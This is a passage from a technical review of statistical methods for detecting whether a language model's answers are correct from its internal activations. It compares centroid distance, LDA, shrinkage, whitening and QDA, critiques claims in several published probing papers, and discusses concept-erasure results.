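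In the six-way comparison on Qwen2-7B, centroid distance reached an AUC of 0.913 and logistic regression 0.910, with standard deviations of about 0.04. The table above lists 0.891 and 0.885 for what appears to be the same model, dataset and number of dimensions. The gap between the two runs is several times larger than the gap between the two methods in either run, so the methods can only be compared using scores from the same run.

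### Why the units of measurement matter

Euclidean distance adds up squared differences over all coordinates, so a coordinate with a larger scale counts for more. Multiplying one coordinate by s multiplies both the mean difference and the activation in that coordinate by s, so their product in the linear score is multiplied by s². Logistic regression without a penalty avoids this problem because it can shrink the coordinate's weight to compensate.

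The eight points show how much this can matter. The table gives the AUC of the squared-distance rule under different choices of units.

| Units | AUC |
|---|---|
| Second coordinate halved | 1.000 |
| Original units | 0.969 |
| Both coordinates standardised | 0.938 |
| Second coordinate multiplied by 10 | 0.688 |

Standardising stops any coordinate from dominating the distance merely because its numbers are large, but it makes the result slightly worse here.

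A few coordinates of an activation can be far larger than the rest, so there is a serious risk that they dominate the comparison of distances. For example, a coordinate might have a standard deviation of 100 and no relation to correctness. With 500 correct and 500 incorrect training examples, chance will typically produce a difference of about 6 between its two class means. The rule uses this difference as a weight, so the coordinate makes the score of a new activation fluctuate by about 6 × 100 = 600. A useful coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 and a true mean difference of 1 separates the average scores of the classes by only 1. A hundred such coordinates would separate them by about 100, which is still much smaller than the fluctuations from the one useless coordinate.

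Something similar happens in GPT-2. The next table gives the AUC of the centroid rule on the full activation, before and after standardising, for the five models that have both figures. The last column gives the rule's AUC after projection onto 8 PLS dimensions. It comes from a separate run, so the numbers differ somewhat from those in the nine-model table.

| Model | Full activation, unscaled | Full activation, standardised | 8 PLS dimensions |
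|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.777 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.729 | 0.746 | 0.785 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.904 | 0.910 | 0.944 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.833 | 0.842 | 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.857 | 0.871 | 0.924 |

Without scaling, AUC falls by at most 0.017 for every model except GPT-2. GPT-2-Large is among those models, so the model family can't fully explain GPT-2's larger drop. The paper calls the standardised figures "raw" in one appendix and mentions the scaling only in a later one. A reader who followed the first description literally on GPT-2 would get an AUC near chance.

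Across all nine models with standardised activations, PLS adds only 0.034 to 0.081 to the rule's AUC, or 0.057 on average. *The Confidence Manifold* takes this as evidence that PLS sharpens the mean shift rather than creating it. The conclusion is sound, since the test answers come from questions outside the training folds and the class means already differ before projection. But the full-activation rule is equivalent to using the first PLS component alone, so the average gain of 0.057 comes from components two to eight.

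### How far the mean difference goes on its own

Lee and colleagues measured the same one-dimensional score on their standardised full activations. Projection onto δ gave AUCs between 0.802 and 0.873 over the nine combinations of model and dataset, with a mean of 0.834. The projected class means lay 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart. For two bell curves of equal width separated by D standard deviations, the AUC is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the measured separations, this formula gives AUCs of 0.80 to 0.87, almost exactly the measured range, so the scores behave much like two shifted copies of the same curve. Penalised logistic regression reached a much higher AUC of 0.952, so using the mean difference alone loses a good deal of accuracy.

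When they removed the δ direction from the activations, the AUC fell to 0.499, and they conclude that the mean shift is necessary for detection. But as with RLACE, a single deletion always reduces a linear probe to chance. This is because removing δ makes the two class means equal, and Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023 that the best linear predictor is then a constant.

In the eight-point example, the direction (−1, 3) is at right angles to δ = (3, 1). The correct points have the values 0, 4, 6 and 10 along it, and so do the incorrect points, so its AUC alone is exactly 0.5. Yet combining it with δ raises the AUC from 0.969 to 1, because it measures variation that also disturbs the score along δ, and a probe can subtract that variation. An AUC of 0.499 after the removal is therefore compatible with other directions contributing a lot, and the gap between 0.834 and 0.952 suggests that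 they do.

### Marks and Tegmark's probe, and later work

The use of mean differences to read truth from language models owes much to Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They tested the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 on short statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". Other datasets covered Spanish vocabulary and comparisons between numbers, and some statements also had negated versions. They computed δ from the true and false statements and called the result a mass-mean probe. They added a covariance correction for test data from the same source as the training data.

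Their argument for the method is that logistic regression can miss the truth direction. Suppose the activations also encode another feature, which varies independently of truth but whose direction overlaps with the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its weights to avoid interference from that feature. This can improve classification, but the weights no longer point along the truth direction. The other feature cancels in the difference of means because it has the same average in both classes.

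To test accuracy, they trained probes on one dataset and applied them to the others. The mass-mean probe did worse than logistic regression on the 7-billion-parameter model and about as well on the two larger ones. They then added each probe's direction to the model's activations while it labeled Spanish translations as true or false. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. With probes trained on city statements, the mass-mean direction scored 0.77 for getting the 13-billion model to label false statements as true, and the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13. Across both larger models and all truth datasets, the mass-mean direction had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, although many gaps were small on the 70-billion model.

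But a strong effect on the output doesn't imply an accurate classifier. A mass-mean direction fitted to likely and unlikely text, without reference to truth, scored 0.70 in the same test on the 13-billion-parameter model, but it did worse than chance as a truth classifier on some datasets. Marks and Tegmark also excluded question answering from their definition of truth, so their results don't automatically apply to answers on TruthfulQA.

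Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer a reason why such a direction might exist. In their training data, true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so a model that can tell which kind of text it is reading will predict the next words better. Their one-layer model memorised individual facts within a few training steps and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, studied a model's own answers and found a direction, read after the question and before the first word of the answer, that predicts whether the model will answer correctly.

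The centroid rule has also been useful for labels other than correctness. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (Cho, Sakai and colleagues, 2025), from a different group than *The Confidence Manifold*, classified texts by the nearest class mean in the last layer. With 16 examples per class, this method beat the strongest competing method that uses the model's output probabilities by roughly 20%, averaged over ten datasets. It scores each class by its negative unsquared distance, but squaring the distance would not change the results because only the nearest class is used.

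*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) uses "centroid" to mean a quantity computed for each input from a component inside each layer of the network, rather than a class average. The paper fits mass-mean probes to these centroids in Llama-3.1-8B and finds that they transfer better to truth datasets than ones fitted to ordinary activations. Only the probe's input differs in this comparison, unlike in *The Confidence Manifold*, which compares classification rules on the same input.

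## One covariance shared by both classes: linear discriminant analysis

The centroid rule gives a one-unit step the same weight in every direction. But if the activations of each class vary widely along one direction and hardly at all along another, a one-unit step along the narrow direction is much stronger evidence about the class. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) accounts for this with a single covariance matrix, which it assumes both classes share.

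### From two Gaussians to a linear score

Suppose the activations of correct answers follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and covariance Σ, and those of incorrect answers follow one with mean μ_i and the same Σ. The density of each class at an activation h is proportional to

exp(−½ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The constant in front depends only on Σ, so it is the same for both classes. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the answer is correct are

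½ (h − μ_i)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_i) − ½ (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) + log(π_c / π_i)

where π_c and π_i are the shares of correct and incorrect answers. Multiplying out the brackets produces the term ½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h twice, with opposite signs, so it cancels just as ‖h‖² did for the centroid rule. With δ = μ_c − μ_i and m for the midpoint between the means, this leaves

log-odds = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m) + log(π_c / π_i)

LDA is therefore a linear probe with weights w = Σ⁻¹δ. The covariance correction that Marks and Tegmark added to their mass-mean probe gives the same weights. If the assumptions hold, the log-odds also convert into a calibrated probability, unlike the centroid rule's confidence. The base-rate term adds the same constant to every score, so it does not affect the AUC.

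Ronald Fisher arrived at the same direction in 1936 without assuming Gaussian classes, which is why many papers call the method Fisher LDA.

### Mahalanobis distance

The expression (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) is the squared Mahalanobis distance from h to μ. A difference between h and μ adds less to this distance in directions where the data vary more. When the two classes are equally common, LDA picks the class whose mean is nearer by this distance.

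The eight-point example shows how Mahalanobis distance differs from ordinary distance. Its covariance matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), so the squared Mahalanobis distance for a step (a, b) is 2a² − 2ab + b². The correct point (3, 1) is a step of (−1, −2) from the correct mean and (2, −1) from the incorrect mean. Both steps have a squared Euclidean length of 5, so the centroid rule can't classify this point. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 2 from the correct mean and 13 from the incorrect mean. The first is smaller because the step from the correct mean follows the tilt of the cloud, where points often fall, while the other step cuts across it.

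With the LDA weights (5, −2) and equal classes, the score is 5x − 2y − 7.5. The correct points score 5.5, 11.5, 1.5 and 7.5, and the incorrect points score −7.5, −1.5, −11.5 and −5.5.

### When LDA agrees with the centroid rule

LDA and the squared-distance centroid rule rank all answers identically when Σ⁻¹δ points in the same direction as δ. This happens in two situations:

- The spread is equal in all directions, so Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix.
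- The mean difference lies along a principal axis of the spread, meaning one of the axes of the ellipse that describes the cloud.

Otherwise the two rules differ, even if the classes have the same covariance. Cho and colleagues get this wrong in an appendix of *The Confidence Manifold*. They write that for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the optimal classifier reduces to centroid distance, and later that the optimal boundary is the perpendicular bisector between the means. Both statements hold for Mahalanobis distance, but the paper's centroid rule uses Euclidean distance.

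The size of the error is easy to compute. For Gaussian classes with covariance Σ, a linear score with weights w has

AUC = Φ(wᵀδ / √(2wᵀΣw))

If the class means differ by (2, 2) and the coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 1 and 9, the centroid rule uses the weights (2, 2) and has an AUC of Φ(8/√80) = 0.81. LDA divides each weight by its coordinate's variance, which gives (2, 0.22) and an AUC of 0.93. The first coordinate alone has an AUC of 0.92, so the centroid rule would do better if it ignored the second.

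The next table keeps the length of the mean difference and the total variance the same and changes only their arrangement.

| Mean difference | Variances | Centroid rule | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1 and 9 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| (2, 2) | 5 and 5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| (2.83, 0) | 1 and 9 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| (0, 2.83) | 1 and 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The rules agree in the last three rows, although the AUC ranges from 0.75 to 0.98. A tie between them therefore doesn't show how well the classes are separated.

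There is also a limit to how much worse the centroid rule can do than LDA. If the largest variance along any direction is r times the smallest, the centroid score separates the classes by at least 2√r/(1 + r) times as many standard deviations as LDA does. For r = 9 this factor is 0.6, and the first row of the table is this worst case. For r = 2 it is 0.94, so if LDA had an AUC of 0.913, the centroid rule would have at least 0.90. All of this assumes that the means and the covariance are known exactly.

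### Why the two rules nearly tie after PLS

In the six-way comparison on Qwen2-7B, LDA and centroid distance both reached an AUC of 0.913 in 8 PLS dimensions. A shared covariance alone doesn't explain this match, so it must come from the particular coordinates that PLS produces.

Deflation makes the PLS scores uncorrelated over the training data, so their total covariance matrix is diagonal. Let s_j² be the variance of score j and d_j the difference between its two class means. The total covariance equals the within-class covariance plus a multiple of ddᵀ, which comes from the distance between the means. LDA needs the within-class matrix, and this one isn't generally diagonal. But adding a multiple of ddᵀ to a covariance matrix changes only the length of the LDA weight vector, not its direction (this follows from the Sherman–Morrison formula for inverses). LDA can therefore use the diagonal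 matrix instead, and its weights come out as

weight on score j ∝ d_j / s_j²

The centroid rule's weight on score j is d_j, so the only thing LDA does here is rescale each coordinate by its variance.

These weights also appear in PLS regression, which predicts the label from the scores by least squares. Since the scores are uncorrelated, each coefficient is the covariance of the score with the label divided by the variance of the score, and for a two-valued label that covariance is proportional to d_j. LDA in the PLS subspace therefore finds the same direction as PLS regression and ranks every answer in the same order.

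In the eight-point example, the two PLS scores have mean differences of 1.79 and 0.58 and variances of 1.45 and 0.40. LDA gives them weights of 1.24 and 1.44, and the centroid rule uses the mean differences themselves as weights. Both rules separate the classes completely on these scores, whereas the centroid rule had an AUC of 0.969 on the original coordinates and 0.938 on standardised ones. The centroid rule does better on the PLS scores because the second component already takes the correlation between the original coordinates into account.

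On real activations, two effects of the rescaling probably offset each other. Dividing by the variance is the right correction if the mean differences are accurate. But in the later PLS directions, more of the mean difference is due to chance, and if those directions also have smaller variances, LDA gives them extra weight. *The Confidence Manifold* doesn't report the variances of the eight scores, so it's hard to say how large either effect is.

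The paper's nine-model comparison, also in 8 PLS dimensions, has a column for Mahalanobis distance.

| Model | Centroid distance | Mahalanobis distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.766 | 0.762 | −0.004 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.799 | 0.796 | −0.003 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.797 | 0.791 | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.885 | 0.880 | −0.005 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.859 | 0.858 | −0.001 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.851 | 0.846 | −0.005 |
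| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.919 | 0.918 | −0.001 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.891 | 0.887 | −0.004 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.897 | 0.893 | −0.004 |

Mahalanobis distance is slightly worse on all nine models, by 0.004 on average. The standard deviations between folds are 0.015 to 0.036, so no single difference means much. The consistency across models is more informative, but the models all answered the same questions, so they aren't nine independent tests.

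*The Confidence Manifold* does not say which covariance matrix its Mahalanobis distance uses, so it is unclear what this column measures. If both classes share one matrix and the distances are squared, the column is another test of LDA, but if each class has its own matrix, it is closer to quadratic discriminant analysis. The paper lists Mahalanobis distance among its nonlinear classifiers, which would suggest separate matrices or unsquared distances. However, it also reports an AUC of 0.59 for Mahalanobis distance in 5 dimensions in a few-shot experiment on GPT-2, with what the main text describes as five examples per class. This suggests a shared matrix, because a covariance matrix estimated from five points in 5 dimensions has no inverse, whereas one pooled over both classes can have one. The paper's code would settle the question, but until someone checks it, the column is weak evidence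 about either method.

### Why plain LDA fails on the full activation

Without PLS, LDA has to estimate the covariance of the whole activation. Mistral-7B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so their covariance has about 8.4 million distinct entries, compared with 36 after PLS. Cho and colleagues had at most 1,280 labelled examples per dataset.

The large number of entries matters more because LDA uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, not just the matrix itself. If activations had d independent coordinates and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the variance measured on n training examples would range from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))² depending on the direction. With 1,024 training examples (four-fifths of 1,280) and 8 coordinates, that range is 0.83 to 1.18, close to the truth. With the 768 coordinates of GPT-2, it is 0.018 to 3.5. LDA divides by these variances, so it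 would magnify some directions by a factor of more than 50 only because their variance happened to be small in the training sample.

For such round Gaussian classes, LDA and the centroid rule would be equally good if Σ and the means were known. Let D be the true number of standard deviations between the class means. When both rules have to be estimated from n examples in classes of equal size, and n is larger than d, the separation on new data is roughly

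centroid rule: D² / √(D² + 4d/n)

LDA: the same, multiplied by √(1 − d/n)

The 4d/n term comes from errors in estimating the means, which affect both rules. The extra factor for LDA comes from errors in estimating the covariance. The table shows the resulting AUCs for D = 2 and n = 1,024. If the true means and covariance were known, the AUC would be 0.921.

| Coordinates | Centroid rule | LDA |
|---|---|---|
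| 8 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 256 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 768 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 960 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

So estimation error alone can turn LDA from the best possible classifier into a poor one, while the centroid rule degrades much less on the same data.

The measured results look similar. The first PLS direction is the standardised mean difference, so comparing it with full-width LDA shows the effect of adding the inverse covariance.

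| Model | Coordinates | First PLS direction | LDA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.719 | 0.549 | −0.170 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 1,024 | 0.736 | 0.583 | −0.153 |
| GPT-2-Large | 1,280 | 0.746 | 0.613 | −0.133 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1,536 | 0.833 | 0.730 | −0.103 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 0.864 | 0.765 | −0.099 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.808 | 0.734 | −0.074 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 0.910 | 0.842 | −0.068 |
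| Qwen2-7B | 3,584 | 0.842 | 0.840 | −0.002 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.871 | 0.805 | −0.066 |

LDA is worse on all nine models, but the loss mostly shrinks as the activation gets wider, even though a wider activation has more covariance entries to estimate. The theory of covariance estimation predicts something like this. The inverse is least stable when the number of coordinates is close to the number of training examples, which is about where GPT-2 falls. Once there are more coordinates than examples, many directions have no measured variance, and LDA software usually discards them. The remaining variances are then further from zero. In the round example with 3,584 coordinates, the smallest is about 0.76, so dividing by it does little harm.

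The pattern could have other causes, because the narrow models also have the weakest correctness signal and three of them are base GPT-2 models. Width also can't fully explain the losses, since Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B have similar widths but very different losses. Varying the number of training examples for a single model would be a much better test.

### Unequal covariances or estimation error?

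The explanation that Cho and colleagues give for LDA's poor results, unequal class covariances, has a mathematical problem. Let Σ_c and Σ_i be the covariances of the correct and incorrect answers. Pick one answer of each kind at random. If both classes are Gaussian, the difference between their linear scores is also Gaussian, with mean wᵀδ and variance wᵀ(Σ_c + Σ_i)w. So

AUC = Φ(wᵀδ / √(wᵀ(Σ_c + Σ_i)w))

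The weights that maximise this are proportional to (Σ_c + Σ_i)⁻¹δ. With classes of equal size, as in paired data, LDA uses the average of the two covariances, which gives these weights. So for Gaussian classes, LDA has the highest AUC of any linear score, including the mean difference, however much the covariances differ. A curved boundary could still do better than LDA when the covariances are unequal.

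The paper's explanation could still hold, because the activations are not exactly Gaussian and the argument against it applies only to the true covariances, not the estimated ones. But errors in the estimated covariances are themselves estimation error, and the other results also fit estimation error better than the paper's explanation. On Qwen2-7B, LDA does as well as the centroid rule in 8 PLS dimensions, where the covariance matrix has few entries to estimate. Regularising the covariance also lets LDA beat the mean difference on full activations, even though it does not make the true class covariances any more equal.

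### Shrinkage

Shrinkage is the standard remedy for a noisy covariance matrix. It replaces the sample covariance S by a weighted average of S and a round covariance:

Σ_α = (1 − α)S + αvI

Here v is the average variance of the coordinates, I is the identity matrix and α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives plain LDA, while α = 1 makes the variance equal in every direction, so LDA becomes the centroid rule. Values in between still correct for large differences in spread but rely less on the small variances. In the GPT-2-sized example, α = 0.5 would change the apparent variances of 0.018 and 3.5 to 0.51 and 2.2, and the largest magnification would drop from more than 50 to about 2.

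Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a formula for choosing α in 2004. It divides an estimate of the sampling error in S by the squared distance between S and vI:

α = (1/n²) Σ_k ‖x_k x_kᵀ − S‖² / ‖S − vI‖²

The x_k are the training activations after subtracting the mean, ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries of a matrix, and α is capped at 1. α increases when the covariance estimates from individual examples vary a lot, and decreases when S is far from a multiple of the identity matrix. The formula needs no cross-validation, but it is designed to estimate the covariance matrix accurately, which doesn't necessarily give the highest AUC.

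Lee and colleagues used shrinkage LDA on full activations of about 4,000 coordinates. Their training folds have about 3,300 examples for TruthfulQA and 4,700 for FaithDial, so both are close to the unfavourable point where examples and coordinates are equally numerous. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the AUCs were:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the raw mean difference | 0.834 |
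| Shrinkage LDA | 0.920 |
| L2 logistic regression | 0.952 |

The gap between the first method and the last is 0.118 (0.952 − 0.834). Shrinkage LDA, at 0.920, recovers 0.086 of it, or 73%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the gap comes mostly from the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix in many dimensions, not from nonlinear structure that a more complex classifier could use.

The result shows that the covariance matters a great deal. With a usable estimate of it, LDA does far better than the mean difference, even though it still uses only two means and one shared covariance. One caveat is that the 73% depends on the scale. Converting the three AUCs into separations between two bell curves, measured in standard deviations, gives 1.37, 1.99 and 2.35. On that scale, shrinkage LDA closes 63% of the gap.

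The remaining 0.032 comes entirely from a better choice of weights rather than from nonlinearity, since L2 logistic regression is also a linear classifier. Lee and colleagues suggest that this gap may come from non-Gaussian structure or from the way the L2 penalty suppresses unhelpful features. Their tests reject a Gaussian distribution for both classes in all nine conditions, although with thousands of examples such tests do so even when the deviations are fairly small. Tuning may also contribute, because they chose the penalty strength with the best AUC, whereas the Ledoit–Wolf formula doesn't use the AUC. Even without a penalty, logistic regression averaged 0.928 in their decomposition experiment, slightly above shrinkage LDA, and it is listed at 0.950 in another of their tables.

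The paper's use of the word "Fisher" can also mislead. Two tables have a "Fisher" column with an average of 0.834, but its numbers are for the raw mean difference, with no inverse covariance, as the caption of one table explains. A third table lists "MeanDiff" at 0.893 and "Fisher LDA" at 0.834, supposedly on TruthfulQA alone, which conflicts with the other two. Someone who saw only the third table would think Fisher's method did worse than the mean difference. The paper's only result for LDA with an estimated covariance seems to be the 0.920.

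Shrinkage LDA has also worked at full width on a different task. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) used it to distinguish a model's own summaries of news articles from summaries by human journalists. They averaged the activations over all tokens, standardised them and applied the Ledoit–Wolf formula because the sample covariance could be unreliable. With about 8,200 articles and four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the AUC ranged from 0.986 to 1.000, whether or not the input included the original prompt. Recognising who wrote a text is probably easier than recognising whether it is true, and the experiment did not include unshrunk LDA for comparison.

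### Whitening

The covariance can also be used to whiten the activations before classifying them. Whitening multiplies each activation by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the new coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance 1. If Σ is the within-class covariance, Euclidean distance in the new coordinates equals Mahalanobis distance in the old ones, so whitening followed by the centroid rule is the same as LDA.

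Lee and colleagues found that whitening lowered the AUC of L2 logistic regression from 0.952 to 0.790.

The penalty explains why. Without one, logistic regression could undo any invertible change of coordinates by adjusting its weights, leaving its predictions unchanged. An L2 penalty grows with the squared length of the weight vector. If the activations have a standard deviation of only 0.01 along some direction, the probe needs a weight of 100 for a change of one standard deviation to move the score by 1, and that weight adds 10,000 to the squared length. The penalty thus limits the probe's reliance on directions that hardly vary, where chance patterns in the training data do the most damage. Whitening stretches this direction to a standard deviation of 1, so the same effect on the score needs a weight of 1 and adds only 1 to the squared length.

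Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so the probe can fit noise in thousands of originally low-variance directions as easily as signal in the high-variance ones. Its AUC is 0.790, lower than the 0.834 of the raw mean difference, which uses no covariance.

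## A separate covariance for each class: quadratic discriminant analysis

LDA assumes that both classes have the same covariance matrix. Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) estimates a separate one for each class, so it can model correct answers as tightly clustered and incorrect answers as more spread out, or the two classes as stretched in different directions. The resulting boundary between the classes is usually curved.

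### The QDA score, term by term

Let Σ_c and Σ_i be the covariance matrices of the correct and incorrect answers. If both classes are Gaussian, the log-odds that an activation h belongs to a correct answer are the sum of four terms:

1. + ½ (h − μ_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (h − μ_i)
2. − ½ (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (h − μ_c)
3. + ½ log(det Σ_i / det Σ_c)
4. + log(π_c / π_i)

The first term is half the squared Mahalanobis distance from h to the incorrect mean, computed with the covariance of the incorrect answers. It raises the score of activations that would be unusual for an incorrect answer. The second term lowers the score of activations that would be unusual for a correct answer. The third term compares how widely the two classes are spread, using the determinants of their covariance matrices. A wider class spreads its probability over a larger volume, so this term favors the more compact class. The fourth term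 is the base rate, as in LDA.

In LDA, the two copies of ½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h cancel. In QDA, they leave ½ hᵀ(Σ_i⁻¹ − Σ_c⁻¹)h, which makes the boundary curved. If the two covariance matrices are equal, this remainder and the third term are both zero, and QDA reduces to LDA. The third and fourth terms are the same for every activation, so they shift the threshold without affecting the AUC.

### What a difference in spread is worth

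Suppose each activation is a single number, and both classes have a mean of 0. The correct answers have a standard deviation of 1 and the incorrect answers 2. A linear score can only rank the answers by h or by −h. Both classes are symmetric around 0, so either ranking has an AUC of exactly 0.5. The QDA score is

log 2 − (3/8)h²

when the classes are equally common. It is highest at 0 and classifies an answer as correct if h is between −1.36 and 1.36. Its AUC is (2/π) arctan 2, or about 0.70.

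If the correct mean moves to 1 and the incorrect mean to −1, with the standard deviations unchanged, the linear score has an AUC of 0.81 and QDA has 0.83. The difference in spread now adds less than 0.02 to the AUC, compared with 0.20 when the means were equal, because the difference in means is already enough to rank most pairs correctly.

QDA also has a strange decision rule in this second example, classifying an answer as correct only if h is between −0.24 and 3.57. An answer at h = 10 is far out on the correct side, but QDA is very confident that it is incorrect, because the wide incorrect class is more likely than the narrow correct class to produce such an extreme value. That conclusion depends entirely on the tails of the two bell curves, where there is little or no training data to check it.

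Differences in spread add up over dimensions. If the incorrect answers are twice as spread out in each of eight dimensions and the means are equal, the quadratic rule has an AUC of 0.97. If they are only 10% more spread out in each, the AUC is 0.60.

### The number of parameters

The flexibility costs relatively little in eight dimensions. These are the counts without the class frequencies:

| Rule | Means | Covariance entries | Total |
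|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to class means | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| LDA | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| QDA | 16 | 72 | 88 |

QDA estimates each covariance matrix from one class alone, which halves the data. If four-fifths of the 817 TruthfulQA questions each supply one correct and one incorrect answer for training, the estimated variance along a direction whose true variance is 1 could range from about 0.79 to 1.23. A rough calculation suggests that this noise would lower QDA's AUC by less than 0.01 if the true covariances were equal. On the full activations of Qwen2-7B, QDA would have to estimate almost 13 million covariance entries, so it is only practical with very heavy regularisation.

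Even in eight dimensions, the covariance matrices may understate how widely new answers spread, because the matrices and the PLS subspace are fitted to the same training answers.

### The result on Qwen2-7B

The six-way comparison in *The Confidence Manifold* includes the only result labelled QDA in either of the main studies.

| Method | AUC | Standard deviation between folds |
|---|---|---|
| QDA | 0.921 | 0.037 |
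| Distance to class means | 0.913 | 0.043 |
| LDA | 0.913 | 0.038 |
| Logistic regression | 0.910 | 0.039 |

QDA has the highest AUC of all six methods, so Cho and colleagues are wrong to conclude from this table that two centroids are "optimal among the geometric classifiers tested in this subspace". They could fairly have said that the centroid rule comes within 0.008 of QDA's AUC with fewer than a fifth of the parameters. Given the spread between folds, chance could explain QDA's advantage.

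The paper gives three accounts of the covariances. According to the main text, methods that model covariance gain nothing. According to the discussion of this table, the two classes have slightly different shapes, and QDA benefits from the difference. A later appendix attributes LDA's poor results on full activations to unequal covariances. The second account fits the table best, if QDA's gain is real.

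A small gain doesn't imply a small difference in shape, as the one-dimensional example showed. If the mean shift and the difference in shape provided independent evidence, the shape would need an AUC of roughly 0.65 on its own to raise the combined AUC from 0.913 to 0.921. It would reach that if the incorrect answers were about 15% more spread out than the correct ones in each of the eight dimensions. The QDA result doesn't show whether the true difference is closer to this or to zero.

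If the Mahalanobis column in the paper's nine-model table used squared distances with one matrix per class, it is a second test of QDA, because the third and fourth terms of the score don't affect the AUC. In that case, QDA's AUC on Qwen2-7B was 0.004 lower than the centroid rule's in one run and 0.008 higher in the other. Running QDA on the other ten models would take little compute and be more informative than either of these results.

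### Do the two classes have the same shape?

Lee and colleagues compared the classes' covariance matrices directly on TruthfulQA by correlating their 20 largest eigenvalues, which are the variances along the 20 widest axes of each class's cloud. The correlation was 0.964 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.980 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.982 for Mistral-7B. They conclude that the signal is a shift in the mean rather than a difference in covariance.

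The correlation is a poor test of this, for three reasons.

The correlation ignores overall scale, so it is exactly 1 even when every eigenvalue of one class is four times that of the other. In eight dimensions, this is the example of doubled spread, where a quadratic rule reaches 0.97 from the difference in spread alone.

It also ignores direction. Suppose the correct answers have variances of 9 and 1 along two axes, and the incorrect answers have variances of 1 and 9 along the same axes. Both covariance matrices have eigenvalues 9 and 1. If the means are equal, every linear rule has an AUC of 0.5, while QDA reaches 0.90 because the two classes vary most along different axes.

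The correlation between two sorted lists of eigenvalues is high for almost any two lists that fall steeply. For example, if one class has eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/20 and another has 1, 1/4, 1/9, ..., 1/400, the correlation is 0.96, about the same as for Qwen2.5-7B, even though the smallest eigenvalues differ by a factor of 20. A quadratic rule would separate these two classes almost perfectly if their axes coincided.

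The data also make a high correlation likely. The correct and incorrect answers come from the same TruthfulQA questions, and the directions of greatest variance in the activations probably reflect topic and wording. The two classes would share those directions even if their covariances differed in the directions that matter for correctness. A better comparison would use the eigenvalues of Σ_c⁻¹Σ_i in the reduced subspace. These are ratios of variances, and they all equal 1 if and only if the two matrices are the same. For the example with variances of 9 and 1, they are 1/9 and 9.

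A second piece of evidence comes from a method that Lee and colleagues call CovFisher, which has a mean AUC of 0.834, well below the 0.952 of L2 logistic regression. It projects the activations onto the 20 leading eigenvectors of the difference between the two covariance matrices, then fits a logistic regression to the 20 projected coordinates. Because that regression is linear, it can only use differences between the class means along those directions, so the result doesn't properly test whether covariance information helps. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, CovFisher would find the right direction and still have an AUC of 0.5. Adding the squares and products of the 20 coordinates as inputs would have let the regression use the differences in covariance.

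So neither result establishes that the covariances are equal. They are compatible with equal covariances, and also with differences large enough to matter.

### What erasure experiments can show

Another way to look for a signal beyond the mean shift is to delete the shift and test what remains. When Lee and colleagues deleted δ, they got an average AUC of 0.499, with a range of 0.490 to 0.506 across all nine conditions. Their "mean-centered (oracle)" variant gave 0.503.

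Cho and colleagues used RLACE, which *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes as an adversarial game. A linear predictor tries to recover the label, and a linear transformation of limited rank tries to prevent it. The results for five models were:

| Model | AUC before | AUC afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.941 | 0.479 | −0.462 |
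| Mistral-7B | 0.918 | 0.498 | −0.420 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.908 | 0.505 | −0.403 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.792 | 0.505 | −0.287 |
| GPT-2 | 0.766 | 0.482 | −0.284 |

These results look like strong evidence that the mean shift is the whole signal. But a linear probe would drop to chance even if the classes had very different covariances. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved the general result, and for two classes the argument is short:

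1. Take any linear score, wᵀh + b, and any convex loss, such as the log loss that logistic regression minimises.
2. Because the loss is convex, its average over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average score. This is Jensen's inequality.
3. The average score of a class is wᵀμ + b, where μ is the class mean. If the two means are equal, both classes have the same average score.
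4. The probe therefore does no better than one that gives every answer that same score.

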